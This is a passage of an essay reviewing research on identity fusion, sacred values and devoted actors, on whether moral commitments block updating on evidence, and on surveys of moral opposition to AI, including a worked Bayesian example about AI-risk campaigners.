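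Each fighter saw three circles on a screen, representing himself, his group and his value. The researchers told him that his group and his value had become incompatible and asked him to move his own circle to one or the other. At least once, 86% chose a value over a group, and 59% chose a value over their own family. Those who chose the value also endorsed more sacrifices from a list of five that included dying, undertaking a suicide attack and torturing women and children. But the list also included letting one's family suffer, which is close to the choice the fighters had already made between family and value. The researchers gave the same choice to 545 Spaniards who were in both states, and more than 77% chose their family. The minority who chose the value were more willing to sacrifice for it, though the difference explained only about 4% of the variation.

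More than half of the fighters had been wounded, and the wounded men expressed more willingness to sacrifice than the others. This is one of the few links in the research between what people said and what they did, but the cause is unclear. Greater willingness to sacrifice may have led to the injuries, or being injured may have strengthened the fighters' resolve.

The same study came closest to testing whether devoted actors weigh their chances. If they did, fighters should have been more willing to make sacrifices when their own side was physically stronger. The researchers had fighters enlarge or shrink drawings of bodies to show each side's physical strength (men and weapons) and "spiritual" strength (conviction and courage). The gap in spiritual strength between their own group and the Islamic State predicted their willingness to sacrifice, but the gap in physical strength did not.

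Atran's group takes this as evidence against cost–benefit calculation. It could equally mean that people still care about the result but estimate the odds differently, because they expect their conviction to help them win. In one of the group's online studies, participants rated spiritual strength as more important than physical strength for winning a battle. The Spaniards in both states who had written about jihadis saw their own side as stronger and the jihadis as weaker than other participants did.

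A study of the 2011 Libyan revolution points to the group, rather than the value, as the source of devotion. In *Brothers in arms* (2014), Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues found that nearly half of the frontline fighters felt a stronger bond with each other than with their families. Harvey Whitehouse, an anthropologist who had helped Swann develop fusion theory, described the sample in The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity* as 179 people from four battalions in the city of Misrata. Some had fought, while others had repaired vehicles or driven ambulances. According to the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms ‘bond like family’* (2014), the fighters were more likely than the non-fighters to choose their battalion over their family. The researchers attributed this to shared hardship, which would make fusion partly a result of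 going to the front and not only a reason for going.

Atran's group objected that the Libyan study had not measured values. The objection is fair, but the two studies are still compatible, because the Libyans chose between two groups while the fighters in Iraq chose between a group and a value.

### Willingness to fight in a brain scanner

For *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, researchers surveyed 146 Pakistani men in and around Barcelona and scanned 30 who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, approved of violence against civilians and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. In the scanner, each man rated his willingness to fight and die for six values he held sacred and six he did not. The average rating was 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others, and the men answered about three-quarters of a second faster for the sacred values.

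Brain regions linked with weighing costs were less active for sacred values even after the researchers controlled for answering speed, emotional intensity, familiarity and how often the men thought about each subject. But inferring a mental process from a region's activity is uncertain, because the same region serves many purposes. The researchers suggest that sacred values may work as ready-made rules that make a decision easy. A man who had carefully weighed the costs years earlier and settled the matter might produce the same scan.

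In the second half of the experiment, the researchers showed the men what they presented as the average opinion of Barcelona's Pakistani community. For some values, they set this average two points below the man's own rating. When the men rated those values again, their willingness to fight and die had fallen for both sacred and ordinary values, with no detectable difference between the two (p = .67), although the men reported more outrage at their peers' lower ratings when the value was sacred. So a person may keep a sacred value and still be open to persuasion about what to do for it. The study had no control group of non-radicals, and it measured stated willingness, not behaviour.

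### The 2025 restatement

In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran extends the hypothesis from close friends in Morocco to whole nations. He reports a representative survey of 500 people in Gaza in January 2025, after 15 months of war. Roughly a fifth were fused with Palestine and held sharia as the law of the land sacred, and only this group averaged above the midpoint in willingness to sacrifice for it. In a survey of 613 Taiwanese whom an invasion would directly involve, such as reservists and first responders, 49% were fused with Taiwan and held democracy sacred, and fusion and the sacred value again interacted. Atran treats fusion with friends and fusion with a nation as the same phenomenon, and the similar results give him some support.

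Atran also proposes that fusion makes people see their side as spiritually strong, which strengthens their trust in it, and that this trust leads to sacrifice. He reports that this causal sequence fitted the data in 17 studies. A good fit shows that the sequence is possible, but not that events happened in that order.

According to Atran, people become devoted actors through a threat to their group's existence, a shared moral story, ritual, trusted leaders and common hardship. He illustrates these mostly with historical cases, such as the Soviet defenders of Stalingrad, rather than with measurements. In one of his research group's experiments, people who felt socially excluded began to treat as sacred some values that had previously been only important to them, and became more willing to sacrifice for them.

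### Do sacred values add anything to fusion?

Whitehouse doubts that sacred values do much to motivate sacrifice on their own. He argues that beliefs can come to seem sacred because they are closely linked to a group, and that fusion with the group is what drives the sacrifice. He also objects that measures of sacred values resemble measures of willingness to sacrifice for them. If researchers identify a sacred value by a person's refusal to give it up at any price, then explaining the refusal by the value's sacredness is circular.

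Atran and Gómez (2018), in *What motivates devoted actors to extreme sacrifice, identity fusion, or sacred values?*, reply that the measure of sacred values concerns refusing a material exchange, while the measure of sacrifice concerns acts such as dying or letting one's family suffer. The Moroccan results support them. In Sidi Moumen, people who held sharia sacred but were not fused with their friends averaged below the midpoint of the sacrifice scale, which would be odd if both measures captured the same thing.

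The charge is harder to answer when Atran's group defines sacredness more broadly. *What Sustains Wars* lists actions "dissociated from calculated risks, costs, or rewards" among the features of sacred values. If this is part of the definition, researchers cannot discover that devoted actors ignore risks and rewards, because anyone influenced by them would not count as holding a sacred value. Researchers can test the hypothesis only if they identify sacred values by people's refusal to trade them and measure sensitivity to risk separately.

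Swann's group made its most direct challenge by comparing the measures. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) reports six online studies, five in the United States and one in Spain, with 1,272 participants in total. Three studies concerned gun control and three abortion. Participants completed scales of sacredness, moral conviction and fusion with their own position, then said how willing they were to fight or die for it.

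Fusion, sacred values and moral conviction each usually predicted willingness on their own. When the researchers tested them together, fusion was always the strongest predictor. On seven-point scales, a one-point rise in fusion went with a rise of 0.14 to 0.37 points in willingness, though the smallest estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The sacred-value scale added to the prediction in only one study, and moral conviction in only one other. No study showed an interaction between sacredness and fusion. Newson and colleagues, citing a review of research on radicalisation, likewise describe fusion as the strongest of dozens of predictors.

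These results weaken the case for measuring sacredness, but they do not refute Atran's hypothesis. Martel and colleagues measured fusion with a position on guns or abortion, whereas the hypothesis concerns fusion with a group. The first five studies included no threat, and the sixth threatened participants' view of their own character, not the value. The researchers also excluded people with outlying scores on any of the scales. This is a common precaution, but it could have removed the people the hypothesis is about. Two of the samples had just over 100 people, too few to detect a modest interaction. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that their fusion scale may simply be a better instrument, and that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups.

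Atran and Gómez also report that sacredness and fusion were uncorrelated in Morocco and Spain, so neither could be a by-product of the other. They cite the Itza' Maya of lowland Guatemala, who make considerable sacrifices to care for the rainforest out of strong spiritual values, without significant group bonding.

Atran's group, however, has blurred the distinction between fusion and sacredness. In several later studies, including one of jihadists in Spanish prisons, the researchers used fusion with a value as a stand-in for holding it sacred, so those studies can't show that sacredness adds anything to fusion. Both camps now find that feeling at one with a value predicts willingness to sacrifice for it, which suggests they agree on more than their vocabulary implies. They still disagree about whether refusing to trade a value matters once fusion is taken into account, and Gómez has published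 on both sides of that question. On present evidence, the refusal matters mainly under threat, and the studies that show this come from Atran and his collaborators.

### What carries over to peaceful causes

Atran names Martin Luther King and Gandhi as people whose sacred values and fusion served peace, and he suggests that his framework may help explain activism. Researchers have measured fusion with humanity and with climate action, according to *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025). With only small changes, researchers could apply most of the devoted-actor markers to people who campaign, donate or change careers for a cause.

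| Marker | How to check it in a peaceful movement | Where the existing evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to trade | Offer real money for a signed statement renouncing the position | Laboratory auctions, surveys in conflict zones |
| Resistance to peers | Ask whether members would keep the position if their own organisation dropped it | Mainly conflicts between groups |
| Indifference to distance in time | Ask whether the aim matters as much if success is decades away | Mainly conflicts between groups |
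| Disregard of exits | Offer an easy and respectable way to withdraw | Mainly conflicts between groups |
| Fusion | Ask separately about the cause, the organisation and its leaders | Wars, but also gun control, abortion and universities |
| Value above group | Make members choose between the aim and the organisation | Fighters in Iraq, online samples in Spain |
| Actual sacrifice | Record money, working time and income given up | Wounds in Iraq; donations and student enrolment for fusion alone |

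Asking people to choose between a value and their group may be especially informative in a movement whose members disagree on methods. Researchers could, for example, ask a campaigner for a halt to AI development whether she would stay in an organisation that began to accept slower development instead. Her answer would suggest whether the aim or loyalty to her colleagues comes first.

The interaction between sacred values and identity fusion has much less support outside violent conflict. Researchers found it in places with a history of jihad, in a war zone, among people preparing for an invasion, and among Spaniards who had just thought about terrorism. They measured only what participants said they would do. Two items on the civilian scale, losing a job and going to jail, fit peaceful activism well, but Sheikh and colleagues reported separate results only for violence and dying. Researchers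 studying campaigners would have to test whether the combination predicts resignations or donations better than fusion alone does.

Refusing money is also ambiguous in a movement that believes the stakes are enormous. Someone who thinks a technology has a substantial chance of killing everyone might turn down a fortune after an ordinary calculation. To tell this person from a devoted actor, researchers could ask campaigners whether they would give up a year's pay for a 50% chance of changing a law, then for a 10% chance and a 1% chance. People who calculate should become less willing as the chance falls, whereas Atran's hypothesis implies that a devoted actor's answer would hardly change.

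## Do sacred commitments stop people from updating on evidence?

"Human survival is not for sale" expresses a value, while "AI is likely to kill us" is a factual belief. People can refuse to give up either, but holding on to the value does not require holding on to the belief. Someone who would not trade human survival for any sum can think the danger from AI is small, or think it is large and then update on new evidence by lowering their estimate. A sacred value can even be a reason to update carefully, because people who want above all to prevent a catastrophe need to know where it is likely to come from.

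A refusal to compromise on a value may spread to the beliefs connected with it. A campaigner who has given up a career for a cause may feel that lowering their estimate of the risk would betray the cause, and may begin to defend the estimate as firmly as the value. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed, and comes mostly from disputes over abortion, guns, the death penalty and elections.

### From moral judgements to factual beliefs

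Moral judgements can change what people believe about consequences. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people about artificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, and about real policies. When participants thought an act was more immoral in itself, they expected less benefit and more harm from it. For the real policies, this link was stronger among people with stronger moral convictions.

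People might judge an act wrong because they think it does harm, even when researchers ask them to set the consequences aside. A further study addressed this possibility by having participants read essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or immoral. The essays gave no information about its effects, yet participants' beliefs about its costs and benefits shifted. In a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, Liu and Ditto conclude that in moral reasoning "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve".

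Peter Ditto told Andy Murdock of the University of California's newsroom that almost everyone who thinks torture is wrong also thinks it is ineffective, while people with fewer moral objections very often think it works. But torture could be wrong but effective, or morally acceptable but ineffective. When nearly everyone's factual beliefs match their moral views, some people are probably not basing those factual beliefs on evidence.

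In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call this process factualization, meaning that people build factual-sounding justifications for a moral judgement. On their account, people first come to see an issue as a moral one, then find facts to fit, and then others who share their outlook reinforce those facts. Applied to AI, the account predicts that someone who thinks it wrong in itself to build a mind more capable than ours will tend to believe that AI is dangerous and brings few benefits. Someone who thinks it wrong for governments to forbid building things will tend to believe that the danger is small and that regulation would not reduce it.

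These findings do not show that moral judgement stops people from changing their beliefs. In the essay experiment, participants did change their factual beliefs after reading a short text, although for a bad reason.

### How fused people treat opposing information

Resistance to evidence is easier to study by looking at what people do with evidence. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues (2020), in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, measured how fused Americans felt with their own side on abortion or gun rights. Two weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated task, the same people helped moderate an online forum by deciding which comments to delete. The forum was invented, but on average participants had only moderate doubts that it was real. The table gives the share of comments that people one standard deviation above or below the average on fusion would delete, according to the researchers'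 model.

| Study | Strongly fused: opposing comments | Strongly fused: supporting comments | Weakly fused: opposing comments | Weakly fused: supporting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 223 people | 29.6% | 15.8% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Abortion, 540 people | 36.4% | 18.7% | 29.5% | 21.3% |
| Guns, 371 people | 41.5% | 28.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% |

Strongly fused people favoured their own side by 13 to 18 percentage points, compared with 0 to 8 for weakly fused people. Strongly fused people showed this bias even when the comments were polite, and fusion was associated with the bias equally on both sides of each dispute.

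The effect is modest, and whether a comment was offensive mattered much more than which side it took. In the larger abortion study, participants deleted 47% of the offensive comments and 6% of the others. Fusion did not make people more likely to ban the author of the opposing comments. Moral conviction, the personal importance of the issue and four other measures also predicted the bias in deletions.

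Deleting a comment also doesn't show that a moderator disbelieves it, since they may give the argument some weight and still remove it to protect other readers. The clearer harm is to those readers. If a forum began with equal numbers of comments on each side, and its moderators deleted comments at the rates of the strongly fused people in the larger abortion study, about 56% of the remaining comments would be on the moderators' side. Anyone who took the forum as a sample of opinion would be slightly misled and have no way of knowing it.

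Pretus and colleagues (2023) found that sacred values predicted how willing partisans were to share misinformation, even after accounting for how familiar the issue was and how strongly they felt about it. Dolan (2023) reports in *Neuroimaging study provides insight into misinformation sharing among politically devoted conservatives* that one experiment tested Americans who had voted twice for Donald Trump. Labelling a claim as disputed slightly reduced how willing Republicans were to share it, but had no effect on those who were fused with Trump. In a similar experiment in Spain, fact-checks made no significant difference to far-right or centre-right voters, so the failure there had little to do with devotion. Clara Pretus, who led the research, thinks that sharing such posts shows other members of the group that one belongs. If so, people may share a claim without considering whether it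 is true.

Another survey measured belief directly by asking the same 130 Trump voters, in November 2020, January 2021 and early 2024, how strongly they agreed that Trump had really won the 2020 election. People who were most fused with Trump at the start became more convinced of this false claim between 2021 and 2024, despite years of contrary evidence. Their agreement rose by about one point more on a seven-point scale than that of people who were not fused at all, after the researchers adjusted for how threatening participants found the Democrats. People who believed the claim more strongly in 2021 also showed less change in their fusion afterwards, so the belief may have helped to preserve the attachment.

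But the sample was small, and only about a third of the original 402 participants completed all three surveys. People who were fused with Trump may also have watched different news. *Donald Trump and the Lie* reports 40 days of polls, with more than 20,000 responses, in which the proportion of Republicans and independents who called the 2020 election fraudulent hardly changed, even after important political developments. Most of them were probably not fused with Trump, so ordinary partisanship and constant repetition may be enough to sustain a false belief.

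### Evidence that committed people can take in bad news

People often respond to corrections. Prike, Reason and colleagues (2023), in *Would I lie to you*, showed British participants true and false statements by politicians. Fact-checks raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, reports that it is fairly rare for people to believe a claim more firmly after someone refutes it, but that people still interpret information in a biased way when doing so suits an identity they cherish.

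Who delivers a correction may matter as much as what it contains. According to a Middlebury summary of a preprint by Reinero, Harris and colleagues, fact-checks did slightly more good than harm overall, but those from the other political side were 52% more likely to backfire. *The Misleading count* reports a test of a different correction, a count shown with a post of how many people had marked it as misleading. The count worked better on divisive issues, and fusion with a party or leader made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected both to weaken its effect. These results suggest that a campaigner might accept a lower estimate of AI risk more readily from a colleague in the movement than from an AI company, even if both presented the same evidence.

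An election study also counts against the idea that fused people shut out bad news. In *My Group's Fate Is My Fate*, Buhrmester, Gómez and colleagues (2012) followed 761 American and Spanish voters through the 2008 national elections. They measured the voters' fusion and identification with a party beforehand, then asked them up to two weeks after the vote whether their personal lives, finances and satisfaction would improve. About a tenth were fused with their party.

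Fused supporters of the winning party expected better lives than its other supporters did, and fused supporters of the losing party expected worse ones. People who identified strongly with a party, in the ordinary sense, were more hopeful than weak identifiers after a victory but no gloomier after a defeat. They appear to have taken credit for success but distanced themselves from failure, a pattern the fused voters did not show.

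This is limited evidence about updating, because Buhrmester and colleagues measured people's hopes for their own lives, not their beliefs about disputed facts, and nobody in 2008 could easily deny who had won. But if a defeat for the cause feels like a personal loss, a fused person has a stronger reason to deny it whenever the facts leave room for doubt, as many Trump supporters did in 2020.

### Do people believe what they profess?

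Some professed beliefs may resist evidence because they work differently from factual beliefs. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued this about religion in *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014). In his account, a factual belief guides what a person does in every setting, supplies the background for their other thinking, and gives way when evidence contradicts it. Religious credence guides people mainly in settings such as worship, carries a sense of how one ought to live, and does not respond to evidence in the same way. He compares it to make-believe. A child pretending the sofa is a boat still knows it is a sofa, so proof that it cannot float will not end the game.

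Neil Levy, another philosopher, replied in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017) that ordinary beliefs depend on context too. People routinely fail to apply in one setting what they know in another, so acting like a believer only some of the time does not show that someone holds a special kind of attitude. Believers who refuse medical treatment on religious grounds are also hard to describe as playing a game, although Van Leeuwen can allow that some people hold religious doctrines as factual beliefs.

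Someone might say at meetings that AI will almost certainly kill everyone within ten years, yet pay extra into a pension that they cannot touch for thirty. Van Leeuwen's account suggests that the claim may express group membership or moral seriousness, in which case new evidence about AI would not address their reason for making it. Levy's suggests that they believe the claim but have not connected it with their savings. The pension alone cannot settle which explanation is right. We would learn more by pointing out the inconsistency and seeing whether they change the savings, the claim, or neither. Someone who put the probability at 20% would not be inconsistent, since they would still have an 80% chance of needing the pension.

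### A worked example

Anna, Ben and Carmen each think there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of AI system would cause a catastrophe, and all three campaign against such systems. Researchers then publish a result that is four times as likely if these systems would not cause a catastrophe as if they would.

Suppose the result would appear in 40% of cases where the claim is false and 10% of cases where it is true. Out of 100 cases, the claim is true in 20, and the result appears in two of those and in 32 of the other 80. The claim is therefore true in two of the 34 cases where the result appears, or about 6%. The calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the result is four times as likely when the claim is false, so the odds become 1 to 16, or about 6%.

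Anna updates fully to 6% and moves on to other work, because she had decided that the campaign was worth her time only above 10%. Ben has the same threshold, but he finds fault with the result and treats it as only 1.25 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. His odds fall to 1 to 5, or about 17%, so he keeps campaigning. Carmen also updates to 6%, but she thinks the stakes are so large that she would continue at any probability above 1%.

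| What an observer could check | Anna | Ben | Carmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the result | 6% | 17% | 6% |
| Still campaigning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability below which they would stop | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Probability if the result had pointed equally strongly the other way | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An observer who looked only at behaviour would conclude that evidence moves neither Ben nor Carmen, but Carmen does update on it. The observer could tell them apart by asking how probable each thinks the claim is. If people might misreport their probabilities, the observer could offer bets on events that would happen sooner and that the claim makes more likely.

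Ben could be at 17% without being biased, because some published results are poor and deserve a discount. Researchers can check for bias by asking him, before anyone knows the outcome, how much each possible result should count. Someone who distrusts this kind of research will say so in advance and will discount favourable results as well. The table assumes that Ben discounts only unfavourable ones. After one favourable and one unfavourable result of equal strength, he should be back at 20%, but he would be at about 44%. His estimate also becomes a larger multiple of the others' as unfavourable results accumulate. After three independent results as unfavourable as the one in the example, Anna and Carmen would be at about 0.4% and Ben at about 11%, still just above the point at which he would stop.

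If Carmen said she would campaign however small the probability of catastrophe, her commitment would look sacred even if her beliefs followed the evidence exactly. A fall in her estimate from 20% to 6% would then have little influence on whether she campaigned, but it should still affect other decisions, such as how much she asks of her colleagues or how much harm to other people she would accept to prevent the catastrophe. If none of those decisions changed either, her accurate estimate would be of little practical use.

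In disputes over AI, people seldom agree on how much more likely a result is under one view than another, so the calculation is rarely this simple. The checks still apply wherever people have published forecasts and explained in advance what would change them.

### What a motive tells a listener

Ben's bias does not make the claim false. A woman whose father died of lung cancer might spend her life campaigning against tobacco and refuse every offer from the industry, but her feelings would have no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Commitment can also result from evidence. Someone might conclude after careful study that AI is dangerous and then devote their life to the problem, so a strong commitment does not show that it came before the belief.

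A speaker's motive does affect how much weight a listener should give their testimony, because testimony is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if it were true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. If an expert would call 90% of dangerous systems dangerous, and 30% of safe ones, the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If a devoted campaigner would call 98% of dangerous systems dangerous, and 90% of safe ones, the campaigner's warning should raise it only to about 11%.

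The campaigner's warning is still very weak evidence of danger, and a listener would be wrong to treat it as a sign of safety. If the same campaigner said the system was safe, the listener's estimate of danger should fall from 10% to about 2%, because the campaigner would so rarely say this about a dangerous system. A concession from a committed person can therefore be stronger evidence than many warnings. For the same reason, an admission of danger can be stronger evidence than many reassurances when it comes from an optimist who would call nearly every system safe, or from an executive whose fortune depends on selling the system.

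The discount applies to a speaker's word, not to their arguments. If a campaigner publishes an experiment with its data and code, other people can check it regardless of who ran it. A listener should still ask what the campaigner left out, since people who share only what helps their side can mislead without saying anything false. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* suggests this worry is reasonable, as it found that people who saw an issue in moral terms were more inclined to share news that suited their side.

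It is harder to say how large the discount should be. A listener who knows only that someone feels fused with a cause has weak grounds for a large discount, since fusion correlated only weakly with deleting opposing comments in Ashokkumar and colleagues' three studies (.13, .11 and .08). The speaker's own record is a better guide, particularly whether they have said in advance what would change their mind and, if that happened, how they responded.

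## Has the public's opposition to AI become a moral conviction?

Most Americans who oppose a particular use of AI say they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports this finding, the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and four colleagues argue that people resist AI partly because they think it is wrong, not only because they doubt its usefulness. If they are right, evidence about safety or performance would leave much of that resistance in place. However, opponents were a minority for every use the researchers asked about, and those uses were everyday ones, such as chatbots and AI-generated art, not systems that might cause a catastrophe.

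### Headlines, surveys and a grading task

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues first measured how much moral language appeared in American headlines from 2018 to 2024, using a large collection of texts called the Corpus of Contemporary American English. Inzlicht put the number of headlines at 69,890 in a summary that appears in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. AI attracted about as much moral language as vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and Inzlicht says it ranked above both. Moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

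The comparison with GMOs and vaccines is useful because psychologists have long studied moral opposition to both. But headlines are only indirect evidence of what the public thinks, since editors write them. A story about a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice will contain moral words whether or not its readers have a moral conviction about AI.

In three surveys of representative samples of Americans, between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed outright the uses of AI they were asked about. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral motive. They were consequence-insensitive, meaning they said their position would stay the same even if the expected harms or benefits turned out differently. They also found a little of the practice as objectionable as a lot, and thought it wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs.

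Most opponents gave these answers, but those who did are a much smaller share of the public. If 60% of the opponents of each use answered this way, they would make up about 4% of Americans for the least opposed use and 26% for the most opposed. An earlier version of the paper said that most participants do not oppose using AI. The current version says that "few" do, which understates opposition to the most opposed use, at 44%.

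The pattern also varied by use. An early draft reported that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded possible risks and benefits, but most opponents of chatbots did not, so opposition to chatbots was more often practical.

People who objected to one use of AI, such as AI art, were also more likely to object to others, such as legal AI or AI companions. A statistical model that gave each person a single score for "AI moralisation" fitted the answers better than one that treated concerns about each use separately. The researchers interpret this score as a general moral feeling about AI, and in the early draft they argued that the feeling comes first and the reasons later. The model cannot show either, because distrust of technology companies, or a belief that AI is generally unreliable, would also make a person's answers similar across uses. A survey that people complete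 in one sitting also cannot reveal whether the feeling or the reasons came first.

The last study is the most persuasive because it recorded what people did. The researchers invited participants from two of the surveys back, after gaps of 75 and 573 days, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had earlier scored higher on moralisation used AI less. Use fell by 42% for each standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically differ from the average) in their score.

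An attitude that predicts behaviour more than a year and a half later is fairly stable. But people who disapprove of AI may have less practice with it or expect it to grade badly, and either could explain part of the difference. Turning down a small advantage in a research task is also not enough to show that someone holds a value sacred.

### Which uses people object to, and why

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 40 personal uses of AI, 40 uses by organisations and 20 ways people treat AI systems. Each participant considered 12 of these 100 items. For each one, they ticked which of five descriptions applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged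 from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy.

The researchers predicted each use's average acceptability rating from the share of people who had ticked each description, using a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses. Predictions based on risk and benefit alone accounted for only 69.6%, so people's objections also seem to involve honesty, naturalness and responsibility.

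The table shows how many points the formula adds to or subtracts from a use's rating when everyone, rather than no one, ticks a description and the other answers stay the same.

| Description | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Creates benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
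| Reduces accountability | −0.11 (not statistically significant) | −0.99 |

Perceived benefit mattered more than any other factor for personal uses. The public as a whole therefore does not seem to ignore consequences when judging AI, although these averages could hide a minority who do.

The 91.4% figure needs some caution because it describes averages, and individuals differed a good deal. Only 36.7% of the variation in single ratings depended on which use the person was rating. Participants also ticked the descriptions just before giving their verdicts, so some may have chosen descriptions to match a verdict they had already reached. To check this, the researchers calculated each use's descriptions separately for people who accepted it and people who rejected it, then averaged the two so that both sides counted equally. In this deliberately severe test, the descriptions still predicted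 46.6% of the differences between uses. The true figure probably lies between 46.6% and 91.4%.

In the same check, people who accepted a use and people who rejected it had similar views about which uses were riskier (a correlation of .69), but only weakly related views about which were more beneficial (.20). This suggests that much of the disagreement is about what AI is good for.

Eriksson's results are compatible with a single moralisation score, because Americans seem to agree roughly on which uses of AI are worst, while some disapprove of nearly all uses more than others do. Eriksson and colleagues published their study in a journal in 2026. The moralisation paper was still under review that year, according to the notes for the podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*.

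People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable (a correlation of .22), and the uses people had most experience of tended to be the ones they accepted most. Familiarity may therefore soften opposition, which would be evidence that the opposition doesn't rest on fixed principle. But people also avoid what they disapprove of. In the grading task, disapproval came first and low use followed, which suggests that avoidance explains part of the relationship.

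### Would opponents really not change their minds?

People who say "I would not change my mind" are predicting how they would react to an imaginary situation, and such predictions are often wrong, as Baron and Leshner found with professed absolutes. Some opponents of AI may also not accept the premise. A person who is asked to suppose that AI companions are safe and beneficial, but can't believe it, may answer about the companions that exist.

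That answer is also an imperfect guide to moral motives, because the survey question identifies absolutists and misses people whose moral objection depends on the facts. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, lists resistance to cost–benefit analysis among the features of moral convictions. But people can believe that something is wrong because of the harm it does, and change their view if the harm stops. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a study of a representative German sample, calls strict disregard for consequences an extreme position and notes that most duty-based ethical theories do not go so far.

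The survey may also count some people as absolutists who are not. Suppose an illustrator opposes AI art because companies trained their software on artists' work without permission or payment. If researchers asked her to imagine that AI art was safe and useful, she would still oppose it, because her objection isn't about safety or usefulness. The survey would therefore classify her as consequence-insensitive, even though she might drop her objection if she learned that every artist had agreed and been paid.

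Others may refuse to make exceptions for practical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, a blog post about hard moral rules, considers the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Someone always believes that killing a particular leader would save lives, so without a firm rule every leader would be in constant danger. A person might oppose AI in criminal sentencing for a similar reason. She might accept that a pilot scheme in one court gave fairer sentences and still want a ban, because she expects judges to stop checking the machine's recommendations once they get used to it. In a survey she would say that no benefit could change her view, although it depends on a prediction about judges that researchers could test.

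The moralisers usually defended their opposition in practical terms. Inzlicht regards this as rationalisation. He thinks someone who offers three reasons to oppose AI, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably expressing a feeling. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes a similar complaint about academics. It argues that people are prone to treat emotionally charged matters as moral ones and then look for reasons, so AI ethics presents too many developments as urgent moral problems. Ditto's work on how moral judgements shape factual beliefs gives this explanation some support.

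However, a person who gives up two bad arguments has changed her mind about two things, and her third argument may be better. People may also mention practical reasons because they expect others to find them more persuasive. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could take opponents who say they object to AI's use of water, show a random half of them good evidence that it uses little, and see whether their opposition to AI weakened or only their belief about water changed.

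The surveys are weak evidence about people who fear extinction. Someone who regards AI art as theft may think that talk of extinction is marketing, and someone who fears extinction may use a chatbot every day. The two would also understand the question about benefits differently. An opponent of AI companions can consistently say that proof of their safety would change nothing, because the objection was never about danger. Someone who opposes advanced AI because it might kill everyone ought to say that proof of its safety would change a great deal. If organised campaigners who fear extinction said it would change nothing, that would be much stronger evidence of a sacred commitment than the same answer from an opponent of AI art.

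### Is moral language the problem?

Inzlicht worries about what moral conviction does to debate. Introducing *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, he wrote that attitudes to AI had turned from preferences into "something good-versus-evil", and that people held strong opinions they sometimes refused to examine. One danger, suggested by the essay's title, is that the people most troubled by a technology will leave the discussion and those who remain will write the rules without them.

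The grading task does not show that this is happening. It measured whether people used AI, but someone can refuse to use a product and still argue about it constantly, and a boycott is itself a way of taking part. Inzlicht also has his own view of the underlying dispute, since the same introduction calls AI a "normal technology" despite the hype and doom. Anyone who disagrees will find the strength of other people's feelings less surprising.

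A critic could also reply that moral language suits a moral question. Whether a machine should help decide how long someone spends in prison is partly a question about what a court owes a defendant, and measuring the machine's accuracy can't settle it. Treating the question as purely practical assumes that only results matter, which is itself a moral position. Abolitionists did not make their opposition to slavery depend on whether it was profitable, and few people today think they should have.

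But people have been just as certain of moral views that now look indefensible. Many were sure that homosexuality was wrong, and evidence that it harmed nobody did not change their minds. We can therefore infer little about whether a conviction is correct from how firmly people hold it.

Oldemburgo de Mello returned to the matter in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). According to Inzlicht, who stresses that the moralisers are a loud minority, she accepts that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how moralisation works. The answer probably depends on the use. Of Eriksson's participants, 94% called letting AI decide on nuclear launches risky and only 8% saw any benefit in it, so an absolute ban would sacrifice little even if the risk turned out to be smaller than people think. An absolute ban on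 AI in medicine would be harder to defend, because it would harm the patients AI might have helped. Critics who want such a ban could still say which facts would matter to them, as the illustrator could, and this would give their opponents something to answer.

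## Does the AI safety movement show the marks of sacred commitment?

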